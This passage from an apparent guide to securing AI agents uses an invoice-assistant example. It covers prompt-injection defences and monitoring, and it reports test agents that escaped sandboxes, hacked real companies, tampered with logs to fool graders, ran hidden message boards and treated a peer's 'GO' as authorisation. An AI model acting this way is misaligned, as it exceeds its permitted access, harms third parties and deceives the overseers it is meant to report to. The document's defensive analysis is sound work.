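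This leaves the values that pass through the plan. The hidden line might get the quarantined model to return £48,000 instead of £4,800. CaMeL therefore attaches labels to every value, which *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains as a record of where the value came from (its sources) and who may read it (its readers). When the program makes a new value *c* from two others, *a* and *b*, the new value takes on the restrictions of both:

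sources(*c*) = sources(*a*) ∪ sources(*b*)

readers(*c*) = readers(*a*) ∩ readers(*b*)

For example, the packaging supplier may read its own invoice, but only the company's staff may read a comparison of all the suppliers' prices. If the program combines the two in a summary, only staff may read the summary.

Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the company's policies. One policy might block an email to anyone who isn't listed as a reader of its contents. Another might block any payment whose account number came from an email. A third could deal with the £48,000 by requiring the amount to match a purchase order. CaMeL only enforces these policies, and the company has to think of them.

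### Security and tasks completed

The usual test for such designs is AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in office work, banking, Slack and travel, and 35 goals that an attacker tries to reach by planting instructions in what the agent reads. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of the tasks. Researchers who reran CaMeL in 2026 confirmed that it stopped nearly all the attacks, but found that it reduced the share of tasks completed by much more.

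Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, compared it with no defence and with their own system on two mid-range models:

| | No defence | CaMeL | ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, Qwen3-max | 21.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary tasks completed, Qwen3-max | 66.3% | 43.1% | 64.3% |
| Attack success rate, Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary tasks completed, Llama 3.3 70B | 59.8% | 37.1% | 57.5% |
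| Running time, Qwen3-max | 1× | 12.95× | 1.63× |

CaMeL stopped every attack on both models, but the agent failed about a third of the tasks it could otherwise do and took thirteen times as long. Most of those tasks probably failed because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data, which Peters-Gill and colleagues found to be the cause of most failures. If the packaging supplier's latest invoice refers to an attached spreadsheet for the amount, an ordinary agent opens the spreadsheet. An agent using CaMeL can do so only if the privileged model included that step in its plan.

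Stronger models plan better, and CaMeL reduces their performance less. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The tests used no data policies, so they measure only the loss from the fixed plan.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, tested CaMeL with its policies on and off, running each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks three times. With GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 attempts with the policies off and 18 with them on. With MiMo-v2.5, it completed 34 with them off and 18 with them on. With the policies off, one attack in 240 completed runs worked against GPT-5.2 and four in 382 against MiMo-v2.5. With the policies on, none did. So in these tests the fixed plan provided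 most of the protection, and the policies stopped the last few attacks but reduced the number of completed attempts by nearly half.

Garby and colleagues give a reason for this. In 97 of the 144 pairings of task and attack, the attacker needs a tool call that no sensible plan for the task would include. For example, the attacker can't steal money while the agent is summarising recent transactions, because that plan contains no payment. The other 47 pairings are harder to defend, because the plan already includes the kind of call the attacker wants. The invoice assistant is nearly always in this harder group, since its plans nearly always include a payment.

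### What the 2026 work adds

ToolFence addresses that harder group. In one example, a user asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill, and an injected instruction tells the agent to send the same payment to someone else. A list of permitted tools would not stop this, because the payment tool is permitted and only the recipient has changed. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, ToolFence turns the user's request into permissions that specify the tool, where each important detail must come from, the stage of the task and how many times the agent may use the permission. Ordinary software checks every call against these permissions. If the agent needs something the initial permissions don't cover, a separate model reviews the request.

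Li and colleagues tested how much each part of a permission contributes, using 285 unauthorised calls and 227 legitimate ones:

| What the permission specifies | Unauthorised calls that got through |
|---|---|
| The tool | 89.1% |
| The tool and the source of each detail | 81.1% |
| The above and the stage of the task | 41.4% |
| The above and the number of uses | 1.8% |

None of the four versions refused a legitimate call. The size of each drop depends partly on the mix of calls, because the researchers added some that came at the wrong stage and some that repeated an earlier call. In a separate test, removing the checks on details raised the attack success rate from 5.1 to 24.0 per cent. Removing the reviewing model, which left the agent with strictly fixed permissions, barely affected security but reduced the tasks completed under attack from 44.3 to 35.8 per cent, below the 40.1 per cent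 completed by an agent with no defence.

Garby and colleagues found other problems with CaMeL. Its interpreter sometimes fails to label a value that depends on a secret only indirectly, and the loop that retries failed plans runs outside the label checks and can leak information. Their alternative is a small programming language whose security properties they proved in Lean, a system in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Randori, an agent they wrote in this language, tries out its plan in a simulated world before running it in the real one. With GPT-5.2, it completed 36 of the 48 banking attempts with its checks always on, twice as many as CaMeL did with policies.

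Across three models, only two of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded, and both were the same attack on the same task. The user asks the agent to read a text file and make the payment it describes, but the attacker has replaced the file's contents. The same failure occurred in CaMeL's original evaluation, and CaMeL's developers said it was not meant to stop this attack. Labels cannot prevent it because the user authorised a payment on the document's terms.

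This is almost exactly the invoice assistant's job. If the company tells it to follow the payment instructions in each invoice, the assistant will pay the thief even if its design has machine-checked proofs. The company has to change the instruction so that the assistant takes the amount from the invoice and the account from the approved list.

CaMeL also protects one agent at a time. Suppose a purchasing assistant reads a supplier's email and passes a summary to the invoice assistant, which treats the summary as its user's request. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that text the first agent handled safely can become a trusted instruction for the second, even when both use CaMeL. Their fix sends instructions and data through separate channels and keeps the labels attached when data passes between agents. In a version of AgentDojo that divides each job among several agents, the average attack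 success rate over five models was 12.9 per cent with no defence, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent and 0 with the fix.

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in that test with no defence around it. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that strong models no longer need one, since the benchmark's attacks don't adapt to the target. OpenAI's own automated attacker still succeeded against the newer GPT-5.6 in its hardest tests.

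Agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking are harder to restrict, because the same click can log a user in or delete a file, depending on what is under the pointer. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, made the privileged model write a long plan with branches for everything that might appear on the screen. This kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of leading models on a standard set of computer tasks. However, a misleading page can still steer the agent into a branch of the plan that suits the attacker. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) adds limits on what each branch may do. On its own benchmark, this stopped all such attacks and kept 97 per cent of the usefulness on tasks without an attack.

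### The invoice assistant under three regimes

Most companies won't build their own interpreter, but they can choose how much access to grant. Suppose the invoice company compares three arrangements.

With full access, the assistant can read and send email, edit the supplier records, connect to any website and pay any account up to the bank's limit of £50,000 a day, because the £10,000 limit is only an instruction in its prompt.

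Under scoped access, the assistant can read the accounts mailbox but not send from it. The payment service pays only accounts on an approved list, which the assistant can't edit, and only for an unpaid invoice that matches a purchase order. It refuses any payment above £10,000 and pays out no more than £30,000 a day. The network lets the assistant connect only to the model, the mailbox and the payment service.

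In the third arrangement, a clerk must also phone the supplier to confirm every new or changed account, and must approve the first payment to it.

| | Full access | Scoped access | Scoped access with approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thief's email | He can take up to £50,000 a day until someone notices | He can't receive a payment unless someone adds his account to the list | He also has to fool the clerk or the supplier's own staff |
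| A stranger who wants the supplier list | The assistant can email or upload it | The assistant has no direct way to send it out | The same |
| The employee's role-play | Payments above £10,000 | No single payment above £10,000, but perhaps several smaller ones | The same, for suppliers already on the list |
| A dishonest but genuine supplier | Payment of whatever the invoice asks | Payment up to the amount of the purchase order | The same |
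| False notes in memory | They can redirect every later payment | They can mislead staff and delay payments | The same |

Most of the improvement comes from moving to scoped access. The loss to the thief falls from tens of thousands of pounds to nothing, however well or badly the model resists his email. He can still use the assistant to write a convincing summary saying that the packaging supplier has a new bank, and hope that a clerk adds the account to the list, but he could have tried that fraud before the company had an assistant.

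The employee may still get around the £10,000 per-payment limit by persuading the assistant to pay a £25,000 invoice in three parts. Each part would be below the limit, and the total would be below the daily cap. The limit should therefore apply to the whole invoice.

A payment to a new account is a better trigger for human approval than a payment above £5,000. The thief can put any amount on his invoice, and his £4,800 falls below that limit, but he can't make his account one that the company already knows.

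The three arrangements assume that the assistant acts for the company as a whole. If it can use permissions that the employee instructing it doesn't have, the confused deputy problem returns, and the payment service should check the employee's authority as well as the assistant's.

### Approval by habit

When an agent needs more access than is safe, the usual answer is to require human approval. The best evidence about this comes from programmers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks its user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people gradually stop paying attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97 per cent of these prompts.

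That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of those too. Hyrax reports Anthropic's results from a more informative test, in which testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. They blocked about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after fifty or more prompts.

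If the accounts clerk did no better, requiring her approval would stop roughly one bad payment in seven, falling to one in twenty on a busy day. She may well do better, since comparing two account numbers is easier than judging an unfamiliar command. Anthropic published these numbers while replacing the prompts with an automated check as the default, so it had a reason to make manual review look bad. Still, one would expect a drop over a session from anyone who approves requests all day.

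The remedy is to ask for human approval less often. Suppose a company handles 400 invoices a month and three suppliers change banks. A clerk who has to approve every payment sees 400 prompts, nearly all of them for legitimate payments. If only payments to new accounts need approval, the clerk sees three prompts and has time to phone those suppliers to confirm the change.

OpenAI recommends that approval requests show reviewers the proposed effect and its destination instead of the name of a familiar tool. A clerk may approve "Allow payment tool?" without checking anything. If the request shows the old account number beside the new one, and labels the new one as coming from an email, the clerk has something to check. The software rather than the assistant has to fill in these details, because a thief who can influence the assistant's description could make the change sound routine.

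Some evidence suggests that people read more carefully when they have more to decide. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes, compared with 3 per cent of individual approval prompts. Hyrax infers that they study plans but approve prompts with little thought. They may also reject many plans because they want the work done differently, not because of safety concerns. Even so, the gap is a reasonable argument for having a clerk approve the day's payments as one list, with anything unusual at the top.

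### Test agents that reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, three AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests of how well the models could hack. The models could reach more than the testers intended or checked. None of these cases was a jailbreak, because nobody tricked the models into dropping their safeguards and no outsider planted instructions for them.

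In the best-documented case, an outside partner had built a hacking exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. According to Anthropic, the model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that automatically installs packages to scan them for malware. That system leaked credentials, which the model used to enter the company's database.

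Anthropic has found four such incidents, all in exercises from the same partner. In another of the four, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target, so it attacked a real company with the same name, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, and later decided that the models had also behaved badly. Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. When Anthropic recreated one of the exercises, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have occurred if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as planned.

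In a similar case, Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026) reports that an error by a testing partner gave one of Meta's models internet access, and the model hacked another company. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) names the partner as Irregular and quotes Meta's statement that the model exploited a vulnerability in a third-party service. Meta promised a report after its investigation.

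Google's cases became public in September, when the Wall Street Journal asked about them. In a passage Willison quotes, the newspaper describes three intrusions by a Google model. In one, the model guessed passwords until it got in, and in the other two it found credentials in a public repository. Each time, it stopped once it determined that it was in a real company's systems. Google had known since July but decided the cases didn't call for public disclosure, because the model had caused no harm.

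These incidents are evidence about permissions more than about jailbreaks. Anthropic's prompts described a restriction that the network didn't enforce, and the models used the access the network allowed. A prompt telling the assistant not to pay more than £10,000 has the same weakness. Several of the intrusions also depended on the victims' loose permissions, such as guessable passwords and credentials that anybody could find.

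SC Media summarises a roundup of the quarter's incidents, including the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents. The recommended remedies it lists include stronger network isolation, narrow credentials and control over who may publish software. An agent that has to test code has no obvious need for permission to publish it.

Anthropic and Meta both relied on a partner's set-up being closed. Before each round of testing, the invoice company should take a minute to try to reach an outside address from inside its test copy and confirm that the attempt fails.

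An attacker could also deliberately exploit an agent's broad access. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that in July 2026 the firm Manifold Security demonstrated a flaw in Claude for Chrome, an assistant that works inside the user's web browser. Another browser extension could make the assistant read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. The report mentions no victims. Manifold rated the flaw as high severity by default and critical if the user had allowed the assistant to act without asking, because the reading then happens silently. The assistant had standing access to all three services whether or not its task required them. If it had been given access only to the calendar while arranging a meeting, the same flaw would have exposed much less.

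### Misuse of permitted tools, and the cost of limits

Restrictions leave the permitted actions open to misuse. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an agent that runs in a sealed environment but may send email, where an injected instruction can still get it to put confidential data in a plausible message. If the invoice company later lets its assistant reply to suppliers, a supplier could ask what its competitors charge, and the reply would go to an approved address through an approved tool. Label checks like CaMeL's could stop this if someone had labelled the price list as private.

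Requiring approval for the final step leaves a similar gap. OpenAI points out that an agent that needs approval to send a message may already have read sensitive records, and may still be able to disclose them by another permitted route. An assistant that is only allowed to draft payments can still reveal one supplier's terms in a summary that a clerk forwards to another supplier.

Attacks that unfold over many steps are the hardest to restrict. Li and colleagues tested ToolFence on a benchmark in which the attacker spreads instructions over several records, so the malicious step looks necessary to the task. Without a defence, these attacks succeeded 76.3 per cent of the time with Qwen3-max and 82.1 per cent with Llama 3.3 70B. ToolFence did better than every other defence they tried, but the attacks still succeeded 29.4 and 38.3 per cent of the time, respectively, partly because the reviewing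 model sometimes granted broader permissions than the task needed.

Some false details enter through the user. Five of the 285 unauthorised calls got past ToolFence's full permissions, all in one task where the user's request gave the attacker's account as a new landlord's. ToolFence correctly traced the account number to the user. The same thing happens if the thief phones the clerk and persuades her that the packaging supplier has moved banks, and she gives the assistant the new account number herself.

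The restrictions also get in the way of legitimate work. Under scoped access, the assistant can't pay a new supplier on the day its first invoice arrives, can't settle a £12,000 bill at all, and can't email a supplier to ask for a missing purchase order number. Staff have to handle these tasks themselves. OpenAI warns that controls which make legitimate work difficult can push people towards tools with less oversight. A clerk who finds the approved list too slow may paste invoices into a personal chatbot, or ask IT for a temporary exception that nobody remembers to remove.

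## How can an agent's behaviour be watched, and stopped in time?

The company's assistant can still do harm with the tools it is permitted to use, so somebody has to notice in time to stop it. That requires a good record of what the assistant did, a way to pick out the few bad sessions, and a working off switch.

### What to record

Suppose the assistant pays the thief again in April. No suspicious email arrived that month, and the clerk only asked it to pay the packaging supplier's invoice. To find out what happened, the finance director needs five kinds of record:

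| Record | What it would show here |
|---|---|
| Every input, with its source | The hidden line arrived in March, in an email from outside the company |
| Every tool call, with its arguments | The assistant ordered £4,800 to the thief's account under the packaging supplier's name |
| Every memory read and write | It saved the account number in March and retrieved it in April |
| The credential behind each action | The order used the token issued to the assistant for that task |
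| The result of each call | The bank accepted the payment and returned a reference number |

Without the memory records, the April payment would look like a random error.

Ordinary software should write this log somewhere the assistant can't reach. In the breach of Hugging Face described below, OpenAI found that its test agents had sometimes tried to erase or alter their own message logs to fool an automated grader. None of the attempts it found changed the logs that its monitors read.

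Each agent also needs its own credential, because a log entry under a shared one doesn't show which agent made it. Many of OpenAI's test runs shared a credential. The log should hold an identifier for the credential, never the password or token, because logs can be stolen too.

Good records help a company investigate an intrusion. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, ran AI agents over more than 17,000 recorded events to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), this took hours instead of the usual days.

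### Four kinds of monitor

| Monitor | What it reads | When it reacts | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | One action and its details, or a simple count | Before the action runs | Very little to run, but someone has to think of the rules |
| Comparison with normal behaviour | Patterns over hours or weeks, such as volumes, times and destinations | After the pattern has changed | Little to run, but staff time on false alarms |
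| A second model | Requests and tool calls, and sometimes the agent's reasoning | Before each action, or at the end of a turn | Extra model use for everything it reads |
| Activation classifier | The model's internal activity at each token | While the model is still writing | Little per token, but only whoever runs the model can install one |

Fixed rules suit anything the company can state exactly, such as an alert whenever the assistant tries to pay an account that isn't on the approved list. They can also be used to choose which actions get a further check. In Claude Code, reading and searching files needs no further check, and neither do edits inside the user's project, which the user can review and undo. A second model checks most of the rest. Under another rule, the software stops the agent and asks the user after three refused actions in a row or twenty in a session.

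A monitor can compare an agent's actions with its normal behaviour, so nobody has to describe the attack in advance. If the assistant usually pays twenty invoices a day during office hours, sixty payments on a Sunday should raise an alert. An unusually busy month-end will also raise one, even if nothing is wrong. The method is also weak against long-running fraud, because after six monthly payments the thief's account is part of the normal pattern.

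An activation classifier, or probe, reads the numbers a model computes as it runs. Ye and colleagues used one to measure how models confuse roles. The invoice company can't add a probe to a model it rents, so it depends on the developer to do so.

Companies differ in how much of the agent's record the second model reads. OpenAI's reviewer reads the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports an admission from inside OpenAI that this reasoning does not always accurately reflect a model's motives. Anthropic's Claude Code monitor ignores the reasoning and judges only what the agent does. Anthropic regards the two approaches as complementary, because a harmful action can expose a model whose reasoning looks innocent, and reasoning can reveal harmful intent behind actions that look innocent.

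### The checks in Claude Code

Claude Code's automated checks, which Anthropic calls auto mode, have the most detailed published results of any monitor of this kind. The second model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't read the agent's explanations, which might talk it into a bad decision, or anything the tools return. If it read the thief's email, his hidden line could work on the monitor as well as on the assistant. (A separate probe scans tool results for planted instructions and warns the agent about them.)

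With this protection, the monitor would miss the thief's payment at the invoice company. The payment looks like any other except that the account number came from an email, and a monitor that can't read tool results can't detect that. The company would need source labels and an approved list to catch it.

The second model first gives a quick yes or no on each action, then reasons more slowly about any it flagged.

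| | Quick check alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 from staff use) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that overstepped the user's request and got through (52) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Simulated data thefts that got through (1,000) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate in the second row could be anywhere from about 10 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The invoice company could have the same problem, because a model might wrongly treat a clerk's instruction to "sort out the packaging invoice" as approval of a new bank account.

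Anthropic published more results in August, when it made auto mode the default. Auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in a test where the 1,053 paid testers blocked 13.6 per cent, and Anthropic found that its rate didn't fall in longer sessions. Apollo Research, a safety firm, then spent two weeks inserting attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the monitor in response, and the monitor's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. On attacks that Anthropic had never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those the old one had caught.

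In another test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 prompt injections succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Without a monitor, the average success rate against the latest Claude models was already only 0.09 per cent, so this result reflects the models' own resistance more than the effect of the checks. The benefit was clearer for GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, where a similar automatic reviewer cut the success rate from 19.03 to 5.83 per cent. OpenAI has since updated that reviewer.

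Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a test on 128 deliberately ambiguous cases in which the checks missed 81 per cent of the actions they should have stopped. The 89 per cent figure came from plainly dangerous commands. Bank details in a supplier's email are closer to the ambiguous cases. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

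### Judging whole sequences

The assistant looks up what every packaging supplier charges, writes a summary, and replies to a supplier's question about prices. Each step can be a normal part of its job, but together they give one supplier its competitors' prices. A monitor that judges each call separately would miss this.

Anthropic's monitor handles some of this by checking the combined effect of a series of actions. If the agent writes a program to a file and then runs the file, the monitor checks the program. When the agent hands part of a job to another agent, the monitor checks the instruction first, because the second agent will treat it as a request from its user. The monitor then reviews everything the second agent did before the results go back to the first.

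One exchange in the July breach shows why a monitor needs to know who sent each message. An agent recognised that it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems, and paused. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation. A monitor would need the full record, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes, to see that nobody with any authority had given the instruction.

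Reading everything takes longer and costs more. At lower cost, ordinary software can track whether the assistant has read outside email or opened confidential records during a session, and how much it has paid so far. A fixed rule can then hold an outgoing message if the assistant has done both of the first two. If the assistant has memory, the sequence can begin in an earlier session. Labels recording where each memory came from let anyone examining the April payment trace it back to the March email.

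### A million sessions and ten attackers

Suppose a large provider runs a million agent sessions a day, of which ten are malicious. Its monitor catches 95 per cent of malicious sessions and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of honest ones. Both figures sound good. Each day it produces:

true alerts = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

false alerts = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

share of alerts that are real = 9.5 / 1,009.5 ≈ 0.9%

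At ten minutes each, reviewing the alerts would take 168 hours a day, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. More than 99 of every 100 alerts would be false, and the reviewers would probably start to skim. This is the base-rate problem. When attacks are very rare, even a tiny error rate on honest sessions produces far more false alerts than real ones.

In Anthropic's tests, a slower second check kept 89 per cent of the quick check's correct catches and only about 5 per cent of its false alarms. If the provider's second check did equally well, staff would get 8.4 true alerts and 47 false ones.

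Sorting sessions into risk tiers also helps. Suppose 20,000 of the sessions can move money, send private data outside or change shared memory, and nine of the ten attackers are in that group because the rewards are there. The provider could alert staff only about those sessions.

| Arrangement | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share that are real | Malicious sessions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
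| One check on every session | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 0.5 |
| Two checks on every session | 8.4 | 47 | 15% | 1.6 |
| One check on the riskiest 2% | 8.6 | 20 | 30% | 1.4 |
| Two checks on the riskiest 2% | 7.6 | 1 | 89% | 2.4 |

The last arrangement needs about nine reviews a day instead of a thousand, but it misses almost five times as many attacks. That may be acceptable if tool limits already cap the damage they can do. The table is optimistic in places, because the second check helps this much only if it doesn't share the first one's mistakes, and attackers will look for ways to do harm in sessions that the provider considers low-risk.

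A provider can find attacks its monitor missed by checking a random sample of unflagged sessions. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI sends a random 5 per cent of the activity that passes its first layer to the next one. In the example, a single check misses an attack every two days on average, so a 5 per cent sample would contain a missed attack about once in forty days. This is slow, but without sampling the provider might never find out about these misses.

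The invoice company, by contrast, handles only 400 invoices a month, so a 0.1 per cent false alarm rate would produce one false alert every two and a half months. It could accept a 2 per cent rate, or eight false alerts a month, to catch more real attacks. Its problem is more likely to be an alert that arrives on a Saturday and goes unread until Monday.

### The Hugging Face breach as a monitoring failure

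In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was measuring how well they could find and exploit software flaws, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. No outside attacker was involved, and nobody had jailbroken the models. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that, from the agent's point of view, the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat the test by getting the answers.

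The agents left traces for two months before the breach. They had turned an internal software service into a message board where agents that should have been working separately exchanged notes.

| Date | What the records show | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves a note asking others for a missing file | OpenAI's account mentions no response |
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Incident leaders don't yet grasp what this means |
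| June 27 | A security tool flags a scan of the internal network | On-call staff trace it to the test and the message board, and decide not to stop the run |
| July 4 to 7 | Agent activity knocks the service offline, and another alert fires | Staff shut the service down, save its storage, revoke the agents' credentials and then resume testing |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again | OpenAI's account mentions no response |
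| July 11 to 13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion on July 16, not knowing which model was behind it |
| July 19 | An alert at 12:03 (UTC) flags unusual use of credentials | Staff begin stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the breach | It tells Hugging Face, and the public the next day |

The June 27 alert came two weeks before the breach, and the staff who investigated it correctly identified both the test and the message board. They then let the run continue, which is understandable because strange network activity is expected in a hacking test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI admitting that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

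More than five and a half hours passed before the July 19 alert led to a stop. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets from OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. Agents can target a monitor that shares their network.

OpenAI already had a better monitor, which read its models' reasoning, but wasn't running it on these tests. In August the company said the monitor's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

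### What OpenAI changed

On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a new system in which activation classifiers run on every token the model writes. They pass anything suspicious to increasingly powerful automated investigators, which examine the reasoning, the tool calls and the whole sequence of activity. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing the monitored models use, although this varies a lot between jobs.

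The most important change is probably that OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert about it is false. On June 27, before this rule, the run continued because nobody found a reason to stop it.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) set out the layers in more detail on October 29. After the probes, a model reviews recent reasoning and tool use, then an agent investigates the case, then an automated investigation follows, and finally humans respond. The reviewing model normally checks the most sensitive work at the end of each turn. Because an agent can work for hours before a turn ends, OpenAI is moving to checks at least every 30 minutes, according to NDTV Profit.

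OpenAI also replayed the recorded July activity through the expanded system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before they entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so the replay is an easier test than an unfamiliar attack would be.

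In September, a research model found a way to reach an outside chatbot during training. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later. But NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and that staff were confused about whether to stop it. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

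Control Room, which OpenAI announced in November, deals with part of that delay. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Every research job has an ID, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job may continue before producing more output. When a person or a monitor orders a stop, Control Room refuses further requests. The stop can take up to 35 seconds because the software keeps recent permissions in a temporary store. If Control Room itself fails, every job loses access to the model.

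The 35 seconds start only when the order to stop is given. In September, the monitor took at most 15 minutes and the decision took more than two hours, so a faster switch alone would have made little difference. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, presents the switch as part of a wider system covering research, internal use and public release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring now stops a job automatically if it detects that a model has reached the internet, so no person has to decide in that case.

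OpenAI hasn't said how many false alerts its monitors produce or how often it has halted a job, as CIOL notes in *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell how many alerts its staff face each day.

Even 35 seconds is too long for the invoice assistant, which can order a payment in one second. The company can allow for this by having the payment service hold every order for two hours. A monitor that takes 30 minutes and a clerk who takes another hour can then still stop the £4,800 payment. Suppliers are unlikely to notice the delay. Holding payments doesn't prevent email leaks, and the company can't recall a leaked email, so it needs to check outgoing messages before they are sent.

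### When an alert fires

Suppose a monitor reports that the assistant has ordered a payment to an account number that came from an email. As in any incident, the company should pause the assistant and hold its queued payments before it investigates. Control Room works because it cuts off the model's output instead of relying on each job to respond to a stop command. A small company can get a similar effect by sending every model request through one piece of software with an off switch. It should decide in advance who may use the switch, and who takes over when that person is away.

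The next step is to revoke the credentials the assistant used, and any others it could have read. On July 5, OpenAI revoked its agents' credentials. Two weeks later, agents running on a different model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential. Staff therefore also need to replace any key that can issue new credentials, and search for copies of it.

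Someone should save the logs, the memory and the assistant's files before cleanup begins, because saving them matters more than it seems to at the time. OpenAI connected its incident to Hugging Face's because its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response.

Safeguards in commercial AI models may block investigators from analysing an attack. When Hugging Face tried to use these models to study the attack, the safeguards blocked its requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own machines, and it advises others to have such a model ready before an incident.

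Then staff check the assistant's memory against an earlier snapshot. They should also check any other place where agents can leave notes for one another, such as shared folders or ticket comments. OpenAI rebuilt the affected service in early July, which wiped the message board, but agents had set up a new one by July 8. Some of these agents came from a model that had been in training while the old board existed, so wiping the storage could not remove the habit.

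Restoring the assistant too early can undo the rest of the work. OpenAI resumed its tests on July 7, after closing the routes it knew about, and agents reached the internet again the next day. OpenAI now decides job by job what may restart. The invoice company can replay the thief's email on its test copy, then bring the assistant back with permission only to draft payments. After a week or two without trouble, it can let the assistant pay again.

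### Privacy

Like memory snapshots, a log detailed enough to explain the April payment contains personal information. The monitor reads all of it, including the great majority of sessions, in which nothing is wrong. If the monitor belongs to another company, the log also goes outside the organisation. Hugging Face counted it as a benefit of using its own machines that the attack data, including the credentials in it, stayed there.

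False alarms reduce users' privacy and add to reviewers' work. In the example with a million sessions, people would read the sessions of about a thousand honest users a day with one check, and 47 with two. Having software read everything, and people read only what it flags twice, therefore protects both users and reviewers. Random samples should go to a model first for the same reason.

Anthropic limited its comparison of auto mode and manual approval in Claude Code to flagged sessions from accounts that had opted in to data use. Among those, 6.3 per cent of manually approved sessions contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. People who opt in may not behave like everyone else, so the result may not hold for all users.

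A company can't easily ask its suppliers to opt in, but it can delete the text of old sessions and keep only the details needed to trace a payment, as it can with memory snapshots. Software can replace account numbers with codes that only an investigator can reverse, and record who opens a log and why. Staff should also know that the monitor exists and what it reads, particularly since it watches them too, including an employee who talks the assistant past its £10,000 limit.

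## Who has to do the work, and what do standards and laws require?

The invoice company rents its model from a developer, buys its payment service from another business and may keep the assistant's memory on a third company's servers. As the deployer, the invoice company is the only one that can see the whole assistant, but it often has little access to the individual parts.

### Who can do what

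| Measure | Developer | Deployer | Tool or memory provider | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
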